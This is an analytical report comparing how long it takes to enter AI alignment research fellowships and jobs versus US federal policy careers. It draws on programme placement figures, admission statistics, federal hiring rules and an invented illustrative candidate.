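# Speed of Entry into Technical Alignment Research Compared with Government Policy Careers

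## How people enter alignment research and government policy work

Technical alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to test whether they do. AI governance work deals with the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and people do it in think tanks and companies as well as in government. A government policy career is narrower because it means working for an agency, ministry, legislature or international body. Many people who want to work on the risks of AI could plausibly train for either research or government, and they consider how long each takes to enter, among other things.

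The two fields have very different entry procedures. Aspiring alignment researchers go through a loose series of short programmes, most of which set their own admission rules. Aspiring government officials, at least in the United States, apply for a specific advertised vacancy, and the agency must then follow a hiring process set by statute and regulation.

### The research route

People usually start with a degree in a quantitative subject or by teaching themselves machine learning, which means training software on data instead of writing out its rules. This stage has no admissions process or fixed length, so people tend to leave it out when they say how long it took them to enter the field.

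A part-time research project often comes next. SPAR, a remote programme that pairs newcomers with professional researchers, offered about 130 projects in its spring 2026 round. Most take 5 to 20 hours a week, so people can do them alongside study or a job. Undergraduates, doctoral students and working professionals can all apply without research experience, though some projects require particular skills. The programme lasts three months and can be extended, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. AI Safety Camp, an older programme, has small teams work part-time in a similar format.

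Short full-time courses teach engineering more than research. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week machine-learning course in London, with an optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks. Its organisers look for no single profile and have taken people from varied academic and working backgrounds. ML4Good is an eight-day residential course with a governance and strategy track alongside the technical one. SPAR also takes policy projects, so entry-level research programmes serve some people who end up in governance.

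The research fellowship is the most important stage for getting hired. It is a paid training post, usually lasting three to six months, in which a newcomer carries out a project under a mentor. LASR Labs scheduled its summer 2026 round for 13 weeks, full-time, in a shared London office, with a stipend of £11,000. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 survey of what people in the field have written about hiring, describes fellowships as the default way in for researchers and puts the acceptance rate at many of them below 3%. Employers value fellowships partly because someone has watched the candidate work. MATS, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that they gave the most weight to having worked with a person directly, or to a strong reference from a trusted colleague who had.

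None of these stages is a formal requirement. A person with a good record in machine learning can apply to a fellowship without taking the course, or to a job without doing the fellowship. Others go through several programmes in a row.

### A job, a grant or another fellowship

Participants can take several paths after a fellowship. Some get an extension and continue the same work for some months. Some take a salaried job with an organisation that expects them to stay. Some get a grant for independent research, which funds a stated piece of work for a limited time without employing them. Some start a doctorate, which involves years of further training, usually on a modest stipend. Others join another fellowship. LASR Labs notes that many of its alumni have continued working with their supervisors or are doing safety research in PhD programmes.

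ARENA's description of its alumni groups people in further training with people who have jobs. Some became MATS scholars or LASR participants, which means a few more months of training and then another round of applications. Others became engineers at Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, or at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. If an entry role is the first paid job in the field after training, a grant or a second fellowship does not count as one, however well it pays.

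### The government route

About 1.2 million US federal employees belong to the competitive service, the part of the civil service that fills jobs by open competition. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes how that competition works.

Hiring for a US federal job starts inside the agency. Under an executive order of October 2025, a strategic hiring committee must approve filling each vacancy. Staff then identify the skills the job needs, or confirm an existing analysis, and post a notice on USAJOBS, the government's vacancy website. Notices for jobs at grade 5 and above include four essay questions, one of which asks how the applicant would help advance the President's executive orders and policy priorities. Notices were scarce in 2025 because a general hiring freeze, extended twice, ran from 20 January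 to 15 October, with exceptions for national security, immigration enforcement and public safety.

Once the notice closes, the agency checks whether each applicant is legally eligible for the post. Most posts require US citizenship and a minimum age, and some notices admit only veterans or current federal employees. The agency then assesses qualifications. Until 2025 many agencies relied on questionnaires in which applicants rated their own skills, but every competitive hire must now include at least one technical or alternative assessment. Under a ranking system called the rule of many, agencies set a cut-off score and pass the applicants above it to the hiring manager. The agency decides how many to interview and how many times, and then makes an offer.

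According to USAJOBS's *How does the application process work?*, the agency begins the background investigation after the candidate accepts a tentative offer. The offer becomes final only after the candidate passes that investigation and any additional security checks, and the two sides then arrange a start date. The U.S. Forest Service tells candidates with tentative offers not to move house or quit their jobs until the official letter arrives. At the Department of Defense, the offer can also depend on a security clearance (official permission to handle classified information) and on verification of degrees or credentials.

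GSA's *Hiring Process*, which dates from 2017 or earlier, describes a shorter wait at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Candidates who passed a preliminary check got a final offer and a start date, and the full investigation continued after they started work.

Some applicants can bypass parts of the procedure. Agencies can often convert interns into permanent staff. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules across the government, issued a final rule on a separate hiring authority for college graduates, effective 23 March 2026. Congressional offices are mostly outside the system, because a post in the legislature belongs to the competitive service only if a statute puts it there.

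An agency official usually advances through the General Schedule, a pay scale of fifteen grades. OPM's *Elimination of Time in Grade* (2026) recounts that since the early 1950s, an employee at grade 5 or above has needed both 52 weeks of service in the current grade and a year of specialised experience equivalent in difficulty to the next lower grade, or in some cases the equivalent education, to be promoted. On 19 October 2026 the government published a final rule that drops the 52-week requirement, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Employees must still meet the qualification standards.

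This may not speed up promotion much for a newcomer. An official whose only relevant experience is the current job still has to work there for a year to gain a year of experience. The people who gain are those who entered at a lower grade than their earlier experience would support, because OPM counts paid or unpaid work of any kind that built the necessary skills. A researcher who joins an agency from an AI company might be one of them. OPM does not expect a rush of promotions, and cites a federal pay experiment at China Lake that replaced grades with broad bands, where staff at first moved up more slowly than people on the General Schedule. Agencies may also keep a waiting period of their own. Newcomers also need opportunities to gain experience, and Tarquinii (2026), a former federal personnel chief, argues in *OPM is ending a promotion rule* that managers need to pay closer attention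 to who gets the assignments that make people competitive for promotion.

### Citizenship, degrees and experience

Most federal posts require citizenship. Research programmes have no general citizenship requirement, although immigration law still limits who can move to London or San Francisco to take up a place.

According to the Congressional Research Service, federal agencies generally cannot require a minimum level of education, except for scientific, technical or professional posts that need it. A degree can still substitute for experience at some grades. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some government positions call for a policy or law degree, which adds years for anyone who doesn't already have one. Neither ARENA nor SPAR is limited to people with one kind of degree.

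A newcomer to alignment research can join a part-time project without prior experience, but experience matters when applying for jobs. MATS found that organisations were so short of supervisors that they favoured people who could work with little supervision. Jobs building safety methods into AI companies' products require senior engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to acquire. In government, experience matters from the first application because it helps determine the grade a person qualifies for. For governance roles more broadly, the main gap MATS heard about was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government, which makes it harder to use governance work as a way into government. That finding rests on a small sample, as MATS held fewer interviews on governance than on research.

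### Think tanks

Think tanks offer governance work outside government. Because they are private organisations, they can hire without posting a federal vacancy notice or waiting for a federal background investigation. In this respect they are closer to research non-profits than to agencies. Their staff study policy questions, publish, brief officials and propose rules, but cannot issue or enforce them.

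Location still limits who can enter governance work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* observes that people in US governance work will probably have to live in Washington or spend much of their time there, and that work on EU governance will probably mean Brussels. Policy fellowships are fixed-term, funded posts that train people for policy work. Some place their fellows in government offices and others in think tanks, which blurs the line between the two kinds of employer. Comparing research with "governance" can therefore give a different result from comparing it with government.

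### Four spans of time

The time it takes to enter either field can mean at least four things. Preparation time is the time a person spends gaining the skills, degrees or experience needed to be a credible applicant. Time to win a place runs from the first serious application to an acceptance, including any rejections in between. Administrative processing time runs from acceptance to the first day at work. In research this involves a contract and perhaps a visa, and in government a background investigation and perhaps a clearance. Time to a post with influence continues past the start date until the person makes decisions that matter, such as which research questions a team pursues or what a draft regulation requires.

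The US government's time-to-hire measure is the number of days a hiring process takes, up to the new employee's first day. It includes the processing and some of the selection, but not the time the person spent earning a degree or applying to other agencies that rejected them first.

Research programmes also make applicants wait. ARENA closed applications for its January 2026 course on 18 October 2025, 79 days before the start, though the course lasts five weeks at most. The wait for SPAR was shorter, with a deadline of 14 January for a start on 16 February.

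Dana is an invented candidate, a US citizen with a new master's degree in statistics and the right to live in London. She applies to ARENA by the October deadline and takes the course in January. She then does a SPAR project from 16 February to 16 May and joins LASR Labs from 20 July to 16 October 2026. These are the dates of real rounds, which happen to follow one another without overlapping. Dana gets every place at the first attempt, which takes a lot of luck. A year after her first application, she has had three months on a stipend and does not have a job. If she finds one and starts three months later, she begins work in month 15.

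If she had instead applied for a federal analyst job at grade 9, for which a master's degree can qualify her, she might have waited three months for a tentative offer and three more for the background check. These intervals are invented for illustration.

| Span | Research | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation after the degree | 12 months | none |
| Winning the post | 3 months | 3 months |
| Administrative processing | a few days | 3 months |
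| First stipend or salary | month 9 | month 6 |
| First day in an entry role | month 15 | month 6 |
| Post with influence | no fixed ladder | month 42, if grade 13 counts and each promotion (to 11, 12 and 13) takes a year |

On these numbers, government is faster by nine months, but that gap changes easily. If the post needs a clearance and the vetting takes a year instead of three months, Dana starts in month 15 and the routes tie. If the post requires a law degree, which takes three years in the United States, research is faster by more than two years. If she counts receiving the fellowship stipend as entering the field, the research figure falls from month 15 to month 9. If she gets a fellowship straight away, without the course and the part-time project, she might also be in a research job by about month 9.

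The last row is the hardest to fill in for either route. Grade 13 is a rough measure of influence, because a junior official in the right office can do more to shape a rule than a senior official elsewhere. Research has no equivalent grades, and a first-year employee's result may change what an AI company does within months or may never be used.

### The claim under test

A common claim is that a newcomer can get into paid alignment research in one to two years, while the public-service ladder is slower. Dana's case is consistent with the first half but, for entry, not with the second. Her government intervals are invented, so the comparison is not evidence about real durations. It does show that the claim may compare different stages, because "one to two years" runs to a first paid post, whereas "ladder" suggests promotion after that. "Paid" could also mean a stipend, a grant or a salary,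 and it is unclear whether the period starts before or after the degree. A fair test needs the same starting and finishing points for both careers.

A second claim, often made alongside the first, is that quick entry draws people into research who would otherwise have done governance work. This diversion could happen even if the real difference in speed is small, as long as people believe it is large.

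The evidence on speed comes from training programmes' reports, admissions figures, public career profiles, official records of hiring and vetting, and the placement records of policy fellowships. Much of it is programmes' own accounts of their graduates. Comparisons of fellows with unsuccessful applicants provide evidence about whether the programmes make a difference, and interviews with employers provide evidence about why the routes differ. The evidence on diversion consists of economic reasoning and a record of some people's career moves, and no known study measures it directly.

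## What training programmes report about graduates' first jobs

Most well-known research fellowships publish a figure for what their graduates do next, and the figures are high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports the share of fellows from its own programme who later joined its staff. MATS and LASR Labs report the share of alumni who work in AI safety or security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* has a similar figure for Astra, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley.

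| Programme | Length | Pay | People in the count | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | past cohorts (over 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025) | over 35% later joined Anthropic full-time |
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | alumni who graduated before 2026 | 75% work in AI safety or security; about 10% co-founded a start-up in the field |
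| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total | alumni of previous cohorts | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| Constellation's Astra | about 6 months | $8,400 a month | the first cohort | over 80% now work full-time in AI safety |

None of these figures gives the time between the end of the fellowship and the first day of the job. Readers have to infer the speed of the route from the programmes' calendars, some older surveys, and what each programme counts as success.

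### Hires by a single employer

Anthropic's figure is the easiest to interpret. It counts only fellows who took full-time jobs at Anthropic, and the company knows whom it employs, so the figure doesn't depend on who answers a survey. It understates the share of fellows who enter full-time safety work, because it leaves out those Anthropic has helped into such jobs elsewhere.

Anthropic put the share of fellows hired from the first cohort alone at over 40%. This is weak evidence of a better result than 35%, because Anthropic had planned the cohort for only 10 to 15 people. At that size, over 40% means roughly five to seven hires, and one hire more or fewer would change the rate by seven to ten percentage points. Recent fellows have also had less time to get hired. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time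 offer, and that the company does not guarantee anyone a job.

Applications for the fellowship's first cohort closed on 20 January 2025, and Anthropic planned to bring the fellows in from mid-March for six months. A fellow who joined the company straight afterwards would have started a salaried job about eight months after applying. The fellowship now lasts four months, so someone who applied by 18 October for the January cohort could finish in May and join the company about seven months after applying.

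Anthropic doesn't require fellows to have a PhD, machine-learning experience or publications, and successful fellows have included people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. They may not be beginners, though, because the company aimed the first round mainly at mid-career technical professionals. An eight-month timeline leaves out their years of earlier preparation.

I would be surprised if this hiring rate carried over to other fellowships.

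Anthropic's researchers supervise the fellows, so by the end of the programme Anthropic has seen each candidate work for four months. Hiring managers told MATS that they trust this kind of evidence most. Few other programmes are hosted by an organisation with its own jobs to fill.

### Alumni who work in the field now

The other three figures show where people have ended up, not how fast they got there. In a hypothetical cohort of ten fellows, eight find jobs within two months. In a second cohort of ten, four find jobs within two months and four more after fourteen months. After two years, both programmes could report that 80% of their alumni work in the field. The measure can also miss a fast entry, because a fellow who got a job in the first month and left the field a year later is not counted as working in it.

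MATS also leaves its newest graduates out of the count. In advertising its summer 2026 round, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and its mailing-list notice for the same round specified that this covered alumni who had graduated before 2025. The current figure of 75%, from August 2026, covers those who graduated before 2026. The last main programme before that cut-off ended in August 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, so everyone in the count had had at least about a year to find work. Excluding recent graduates is sensible for showing where people end up, but it omits the months that matter most for measuring speed. MATS doesn't explain the fall from 80% to 75%, which could come from larger cohorts, a harder job market or a change in who responded or could be traced.

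LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work" in the field, which may include people who have since left, so this figure and MATS's 75% measure different things. Its list of destinations includes the EU AI Act office, a regulator, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. Neither job is an entry into technical research, and the EU job is in government.

### Stipends and further fellowships

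It is also unclear how many of the 75% "working in AI safety" have a job in the usual sense, because MATS doesn't say whether that figure includes fellows on funded extensions. MATS estimates that about three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension, which lasts 6 to 12 months and now pays $7,680 a month. It reports that over 80% of applicants for the extension succeed. A summer 2025 fellow on a twelve-month extension would still have been on it in August 2026, doing full-time alignment research but without an entry-level job.

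Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, gives no placement rate for its 129 alumni, but it names places they have gone on to work, including Anthropic's fellowship. Pivotal also offers extensions of up to six months, and in its last cohort it accepted about 90% of requests for them. If someone went from Pivotal to Anthropic's fellowship and then joined Anthropic's staff, both programmes could fairly count that person as a success. Adding up the programmes' successes would then count one career twice and date its first success to a training post.

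ERA's *Alumni outcomes* gives even less information about rates. ERA, another research fellowship, has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 of them with their employers, which include Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The list shows that some fellows go on to work at such organisations, but the other 170 or more could be doing equally well or could have left the field.

### What MATS's surveys found

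Older surveys from MATS separate some of these groups. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78% is similar to the later headline figures, but only the 49% could have entry roles, and that group includes interns.

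The sample descriptions of respondents' work show a mixed group. One person was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, another was working on an AI Safety Camp project, a third had returned to a PhD at Imperial, and a fourth had co-founded a company. MATS doesn't say which of the two categories each of them chose.

The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom about 85 did not reply. About 35 respondents were working or interning on alignment, so the true share of alumni doing so was between 22%, if no non-respondents were, and 76%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. People with good news are probably more likely to answer a survey from the programme that helped them, which would put the true share below the 49% found among respondents, but the replies alone are not enough to determine how far below. MATS said at the time that it was separately researching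 where each alumnus worked, since that information is usually public.

In this survey, 54% of respondents, about 39 people, had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. MATS reported that 64% of those who also shared details of what happened had accepted a job offer. If the others in that group did equally well, about 25 people accepted offers, or roughly 35% of everyone who replied. MATS gave no dates for the offers.

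MATS ran an extension from 1 April to 25 July 2024 and contacted its participants again about five months after it ended. MATS had selected these participants twice, first for the fellowship and then for the extension. It accepted 36 of 50 applicants to the extension based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and their success in raising independent funding. Eighteen of the 36 took part in the follow-up.

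Eleven of the 18 graduates (61%) were working full-time on AI safety. That figure is a poor measure of employment, because six of the 18 were doing independent research and four were pursuing PhDs. MATS gives two figures for jobs at established organisations. Its summary reports 6% (one person) at technical safety organisations, while a later passage reports about 17% (three people) at established organisations. One more graduate had co-founded a research organisation. Three had no paid position, which MATS called "a concerning finding" and attributed partly to a shortage of safety jobs relative to the number of people who wanted them. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) and had done so.

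The 18 people were not a random sample, and even if they had been, 11 out of 18 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 80%. The market has also changed since then. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from around the start of 2026, MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a research non-profit, was doubling. Anthropic's hiring of its own fellows is consistent with that growth. The 2024 follow-up is still useful because it is the only one of these figures with a known interval between the end of training and the count.

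A newer MATS survey is no better. MATS collected 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025, when it had roughly 450 alumni, and broke down 106 of the replies by cohort. The resulting table shows 83% to 100% of respondents in each cohort at an AI safety organisation, but the written summary beside it gives a range of 50–80% or more. The table also shows between half and all of the respondents in each cohort at a frontier lab, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 results.

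The most recent cohorts make the table even harder to believe. About a third of the 106 belonged to the summer 2025 round or its extension. The main programme ended in late August, in the middle of the survey quarter, yet the table lists nearly all of these people at safety organisations and 87% to 100% at frontier labs. Some of them may have named their mentor's employer, or there may be a coding error. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound, but they are not much use even for that purpose until someone reconciles the table with the summary.

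### The last day of a short course

ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of its five-week course, and everyone replied in its two 2026 rounds. Few participants had a job at that point.

At the end of its autumn 2025 course, ARENA found that 4 of 27 participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time technical safety work within four months. Twenty-three, including one of those four, were applying for such work or planning to. In the January 2026 round, ARENA counted 4 of 29 in a hiring process and 24 who were applying or intended to. In the round that ended on 26 June 2026, ARENA reported that 6 of 26 had confirmed full-time positions, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course or the office that hosts it.

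A five-week course that mainly teaches skills shouldn't be faulted for this. Some of these participants may have found work soon afterwards, but the reports end on the last day of the course, so they don't cover that. They do show that the course usually comes before the job search and sometimes adds to a career that has already started. Eight of the 26 people in the June round came from AI safety work or another fellowship.

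ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material alone. The average answer in the latest round was 9.6 weeks, compared with five on the course. This is a guess by people who had just enjoyed the course, but if it is right, the course saves about a month of study. The application process cancels out that saving, because applications closed on 8 March 2026 and the course ended almost 16 weeks later. A disciplined person who began studying alone on the day of the deadline would have finished first. That discipline may be hard to keep up, since one participant said the main benefit of the course was the structure and motivation to do the work at all. People can also study while they wait, and the contacts they make on the course may matter more to their careers than a difference of a few weeks.

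### From application to first salary

General applications for the winter 2027 round of MATS closed on 6 September 2026, with assessments and mentor interviews scheduled before offers in November. Extensions start about two weeks after the main programme ends and last 6 to 12 months.

| Step | Date | Months since the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Applications close | 6 September 2026 | 0 |
| Offers go out | early to mid-November 2026 | 2 |
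| Fellowship and stipend begin | 19 January 2027 | 4½ |
| Main programme ends | 10 April 2027 | 7 |
| Extension begins | about 24 April 2027 | 7½ |
| Six-month extension ends | late October 2027 | 13½ |
| Twelve-month extension ends | late April 2028 | 19½ |

A fellow who skips the extension and has a job waiting would start that salaried job about seven months after the deadline. Most fellows take the extension, and those with a job waiting would start 13 to 20 months after the deadline. Assuming a job search adds three months, the figures become 10 months without the extension and about 16 to 23 with it.

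The search could easily take longer. One senior professional interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, described an application for a role managing a small team that went through eight stages in eight months. This is a single case and may be extreme. Fellows can also apply for jobs during the extension, in which case a slow employer might not delay them at all.

"One to two years" is about right for the time from the deadline of a successful application to a first salary, if the fellow takes the extension and then finds a job reasonably quickly. If a stipend counts as paid research, the wait is only four and a half months. For many people, the wait is longer than two years counting from their first application. MATS encourages rejected candidates to reapply and says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times. According to MATS, applications for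 the summer 2026 round closed on 18 January, so a candidate who was rejected then and accepted in the September round would wait seven and a half months longer.

Earlier training also adds time. Someone who prepared for MATS by taking ARENA's most recent course had to apply to ARENA by 8 March 2026, six months before the MATS deadline. Their first salary would come 13 to 26 months after the ARENA deadline, assuming no rejections and no gap before the job.

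Even that leaves out the time it takes to become a plausible candidate. MATS doesn't require experience in AI safety, but The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the Kidd interview describes some tangible research output as effectively required. Applicants have to produce it in their own time, during a degree or in an earlier programme. Of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 60% had a master's degree or a PhD. For someone with a quantitative degree and good programming skills who decides today to change careers, two years is probably a safer guess than one. Someone without that background would probably need longer.

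The timeline also assumes that fellows will find a job at the end, and the 2024 extension group's results are a reason for caution. Those fellows must have applied to MATS by January 2024, because the ten-week main programme came before their extension, which began on 1 April. By December, close to a year or more after applying, between one and three of the 18 who took part in the follow-up had jobs at established organisations.

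## What admissions figures and public career profiles add

Placement rates cover only the people a programme admitted. Most applicants to a research fellowship are rejected, so someone considering this route needs to know the chance of admission as well as the chance of a job afterwards.

### MATS's summer 2026 round

The fullest figures come from MATS's summer 2026 round, MATS 10.0. In round numbers, 2,200 people applied, 600 reached the last stage and 120 got offers. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has a more exact breakdown.

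| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage (review by mentors) | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The breakdown has 804 people in the last stage, not 600. The 600 figure probably refers to the empirical track, the largest of five, which 638 of the 804 had chosen. MATS describes the figure as a cut-off on a score, and the scoring formula it gives is for that track.

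Using round numbers, MATS admitted 5.5% of applicants to its summer 2026 round. If 80% of those fellows go on to work in the field, the share MATS used to report for its alumni, then 4.4% of applicants (96 people) would enter the field through that round. The exact number of offers and MATS's newer placement figure of 75% give 4.3%. These figures are projections, since the fellows have only just finished, and they include people whose work in the field isn't an entry role.

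These application figures need some care because they come from an unsigned set of pages that MATS (2026) produced in May. The same pages contain the alumni employment table that conflicts with its own summary. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows, which confirms the number of places. The number of applicants has only indirect support. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the previous programme took about 5%, "maybe 4%", of the people who filled in its first form, which is close to the 2026 rate.

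MATS doesn't seem to have become harder to get into between 2025 and 2026. Among everyone who applied at the first stage, the admission rate rose slightly, from 4.3% for summer 2025 to 5.7% for 2026. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, when MATS had 98 fellows, and 2,210 for summer 2026, when it had 120. Those counts would mean the rate fell from 6.7% to 5.4%, but the 2025 count appears to leave out people who started the process and didn't finish it. MATS put its summer 2025 rate at about 7% of those who completed every stage, and the 4.3% rate implies about 2,300 initial applicants, roughly as many as in 2026.

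Applicants who chose the policy and strategy track got offers less often (17 of 445, or 3.8%) than those who chose the empirical track (107 of 1,683, or 6.4%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 17 may have received offers for technical projects, and the rate for policy places could be lower than 3.8%.

### Applying again

Many rejected applicants apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 567 of the summer 2026 applicants (26%) had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Two-thirds of all ranked applicants got offers, so returning applicants probably had about a 10% chance of an offer and first-time applicants about 4%.

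MATS attributes most of this gap to the earlier stages and concludes that mentors don't see repeat and first-time applicants very differently. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its comparison of 791 last-stage applicants, in which mentors ranked 25.9% of repeat applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants.

Some people improve between rounds, but discouraged applicants also drop out and may be the weaker ones, so the gap doesn't show that a given person's chances more than double on the second attempt. Because MATS asked only whether people had applied before, the returning group could also include former fellows.

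MATS knew the application history of 188 of the applicants whom mentors wanted and ranked. Of these, 86 (46%) had applied before, so they had started trying to get in at least one round earlier.

Some applicants also apply more than once, so more than 4.4% eventually enter the field. If every applicant had a 5.5% chance of admission in each round, 15.6% would be admitted within three attempts. At the 80% placement rate, 12.5% of applicants would then work in the field.

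That is probably too optimistic, because applicants' chances are unequal. Suppose one applicant in ten has a 50% chance in each round and everyone else has a 0.5% chance. The average is still about 5.5%, but only about 10% get in within three attempts, because the strong applicants mostly succeed early and the others gain little by trying again. A reader who replied to Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* expected roughly this pattern, in which a few applicants have a very good chance and most have almost none.

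Applicants usually can't tell which group they are in. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a review of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, found that almost all of them encouraged people to reapply. Many organisations send the same letter to someone who narrowly missed a place and someone who was never a plausible candidate. If the second person follows the advice, they could spend a year or more waiting for rounds in which they are unlikely to get a place. Exceptions include MATS, which writes different letters for different stages, and ML4Good, which has seven versions.

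### Trying several programmes

MATS is one of many programmes, and a rejection from one is weak evidence about the next. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records seven applications by one applicant, yeedrag. MATS rejected yeedrag after a work test, while Astra, ERA and SPAR made offers. The applications took about 60 hours in total, including 22 for MATS.

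*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes the reverse. Astra, OpenAI's safety fellowship, and eight of the nine MATS research groups the applicant tried rejected them. The ninth group, run by OpenAI's safety team, accepted them. They had published mathematics research but had no machine-learning experience on their CV, and they gave up a place on a master's course because MATS was a faster way into the field.

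These two cases show that programmes can disagree about the same person. They are not evidence of how often persistence leads to an offer, because people who get one are more likely to write about the experience.

Published acceptance rates vary widely, partly because the programmes ask for different commitments. The newest figures for SPAR come from an announcement by Kairos (2026), the organisation that runs it.

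| Programme | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants |
| Pivotal | about 3.5% | Pivotal's estimate before its deadline |
| ERA, winter 2026 | about 1% | what yeedrag believed the rate to be |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | about 18% | yeedrag's figure |
| SPAR, latest 2026 round | over 8% | well over 500 expected places for 6,000 applications |

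*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts acceptance rates at many fellowships below 3%, based on its author's unpublished research. Pivotal gives 1–5% for programmes like its own. In a reply to a reader, it also guessed that rates had stayed roughly constant for two years because programmes had grown along with interest. Its own fellowship grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. The guess seems less likely to hold for SPAR, which had 2,400 applications and then 6,000 six months later, although Kairos notes that a lot more of the new applications seem to be of lower quality.

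Acceptance rates count applications, so a 3% rate can understate the share of people who get a fellowship. If 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, each with 30 places, every programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but up to 150 people, or 15%, can get a place. The share would be lower if the programmes chose some of the same people and couldn't fill the places those people declined.

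A programme can have a low acceptance rate and still have unfilled places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Adding places would not help applicants whom those programmes consider below their standard.

### More fellows than entry roles

Getting a fellowship may now be easier than getting the job it is meant to lead to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, but it doesn't list the programmes it counted. If SPAR is one of them, its part-time, unpaid participants make up a large part of the total, since a single SPAR round now has more than four times as many people as MATS's summer cohort. Anyone who completes two fellowships in the year may also be counted twice.

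Job advertisements give a rough idea of demand. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared between March 2023 and March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Of these, 1,571 called for research skills, or about 520 a year. At that rate, four or five people would finish a fellowship for every research posting.

The comparison is loose. The 520 is a three-year average, so the current number could be higher. It covers every level of seniority, and about a quarter of the research postings also called for policy skills. One posting can lead to several hires, and employers fill many posts without advertising on this board. Some fellows aren't looking for work because they are returning to a degree or an existing job.

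Few advertised posts seem suitable for newcomers. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected 69 openings from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were recognisably open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Anthropic's job board, which covers much more than safety, had a similar share of early-career openings.

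The 6% depends on how the snapshot defines an entry-level opening. An opening qualified if its title contained a word such as "junior", "intern" or "fellow", or if its description set a minimum of two years' experience or less. Most titles that weren't explicitly senior didn't indicate a level, and only 11 of the 69 openings listed a minimum amount of experience, so some openings that weren't counted may have been open to newcomers. Some of the four that were counted may also have been internships or fellowships.

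If 6% of the 520 research postings a year are entry-level, the whole field has about 30 entry-level openings a year. That figure must be too low, because Anthropic alone seems to hire about that many of its own fellows each year. Employers probably fill many first jobs by keeping people they have already supervised. If so, there are more entry-level jobs than the postings show, but the unadvertised ones are mostly out of reach for anyone who hasn't won a fellowship.

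No source counts entry roles year by year, so whether they have kept pace is partly guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* found that the fastest-growing AI roles in 2023 and 2024 were for people with one to nine years of experience, and that there were fewer for people with none. Since then, some research teams have doubled or tripled in size in a year. Kidd says many retrained people still don't get hired because growing teams want recruits who can soon manage others.

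Entry-level roles have probably grown more slowly than fellowships, so many fellows may face their first serious delay after finishing the training meant to speed up their entry.

### What alumni profiles show

Public career profiles can include people who never answer a programme's survey. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles that listed one of nine fellowships. The largest groups came from MATS (218), GovAI (118), which specialises in AI governance, and ERA (84). Clay estimated that the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni. The MATS profiles covered 49% of the programme's alumni, who numbered about 446 around the start of 2026.

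Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 (11.1%) afterwards, so a few had done both. ERA fellows were the most likely to do another afterwards (20.2%, compared with 6.9% for MATS). Clay found this surprising because all nine programmes are supposed to be advanced enough to lead directly to a job.

A reader replied that some people need six months of training and funding instead of three. That is reasonable, but the extra training delays them by more than three months, because they have to get through another round of selection first.

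The 11.1% is probably too low. Clay's data include current participants, who haven't yet had a chance to do another fellowship, and people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. An extension of the same fellowship presumably doesn't count as a second one.

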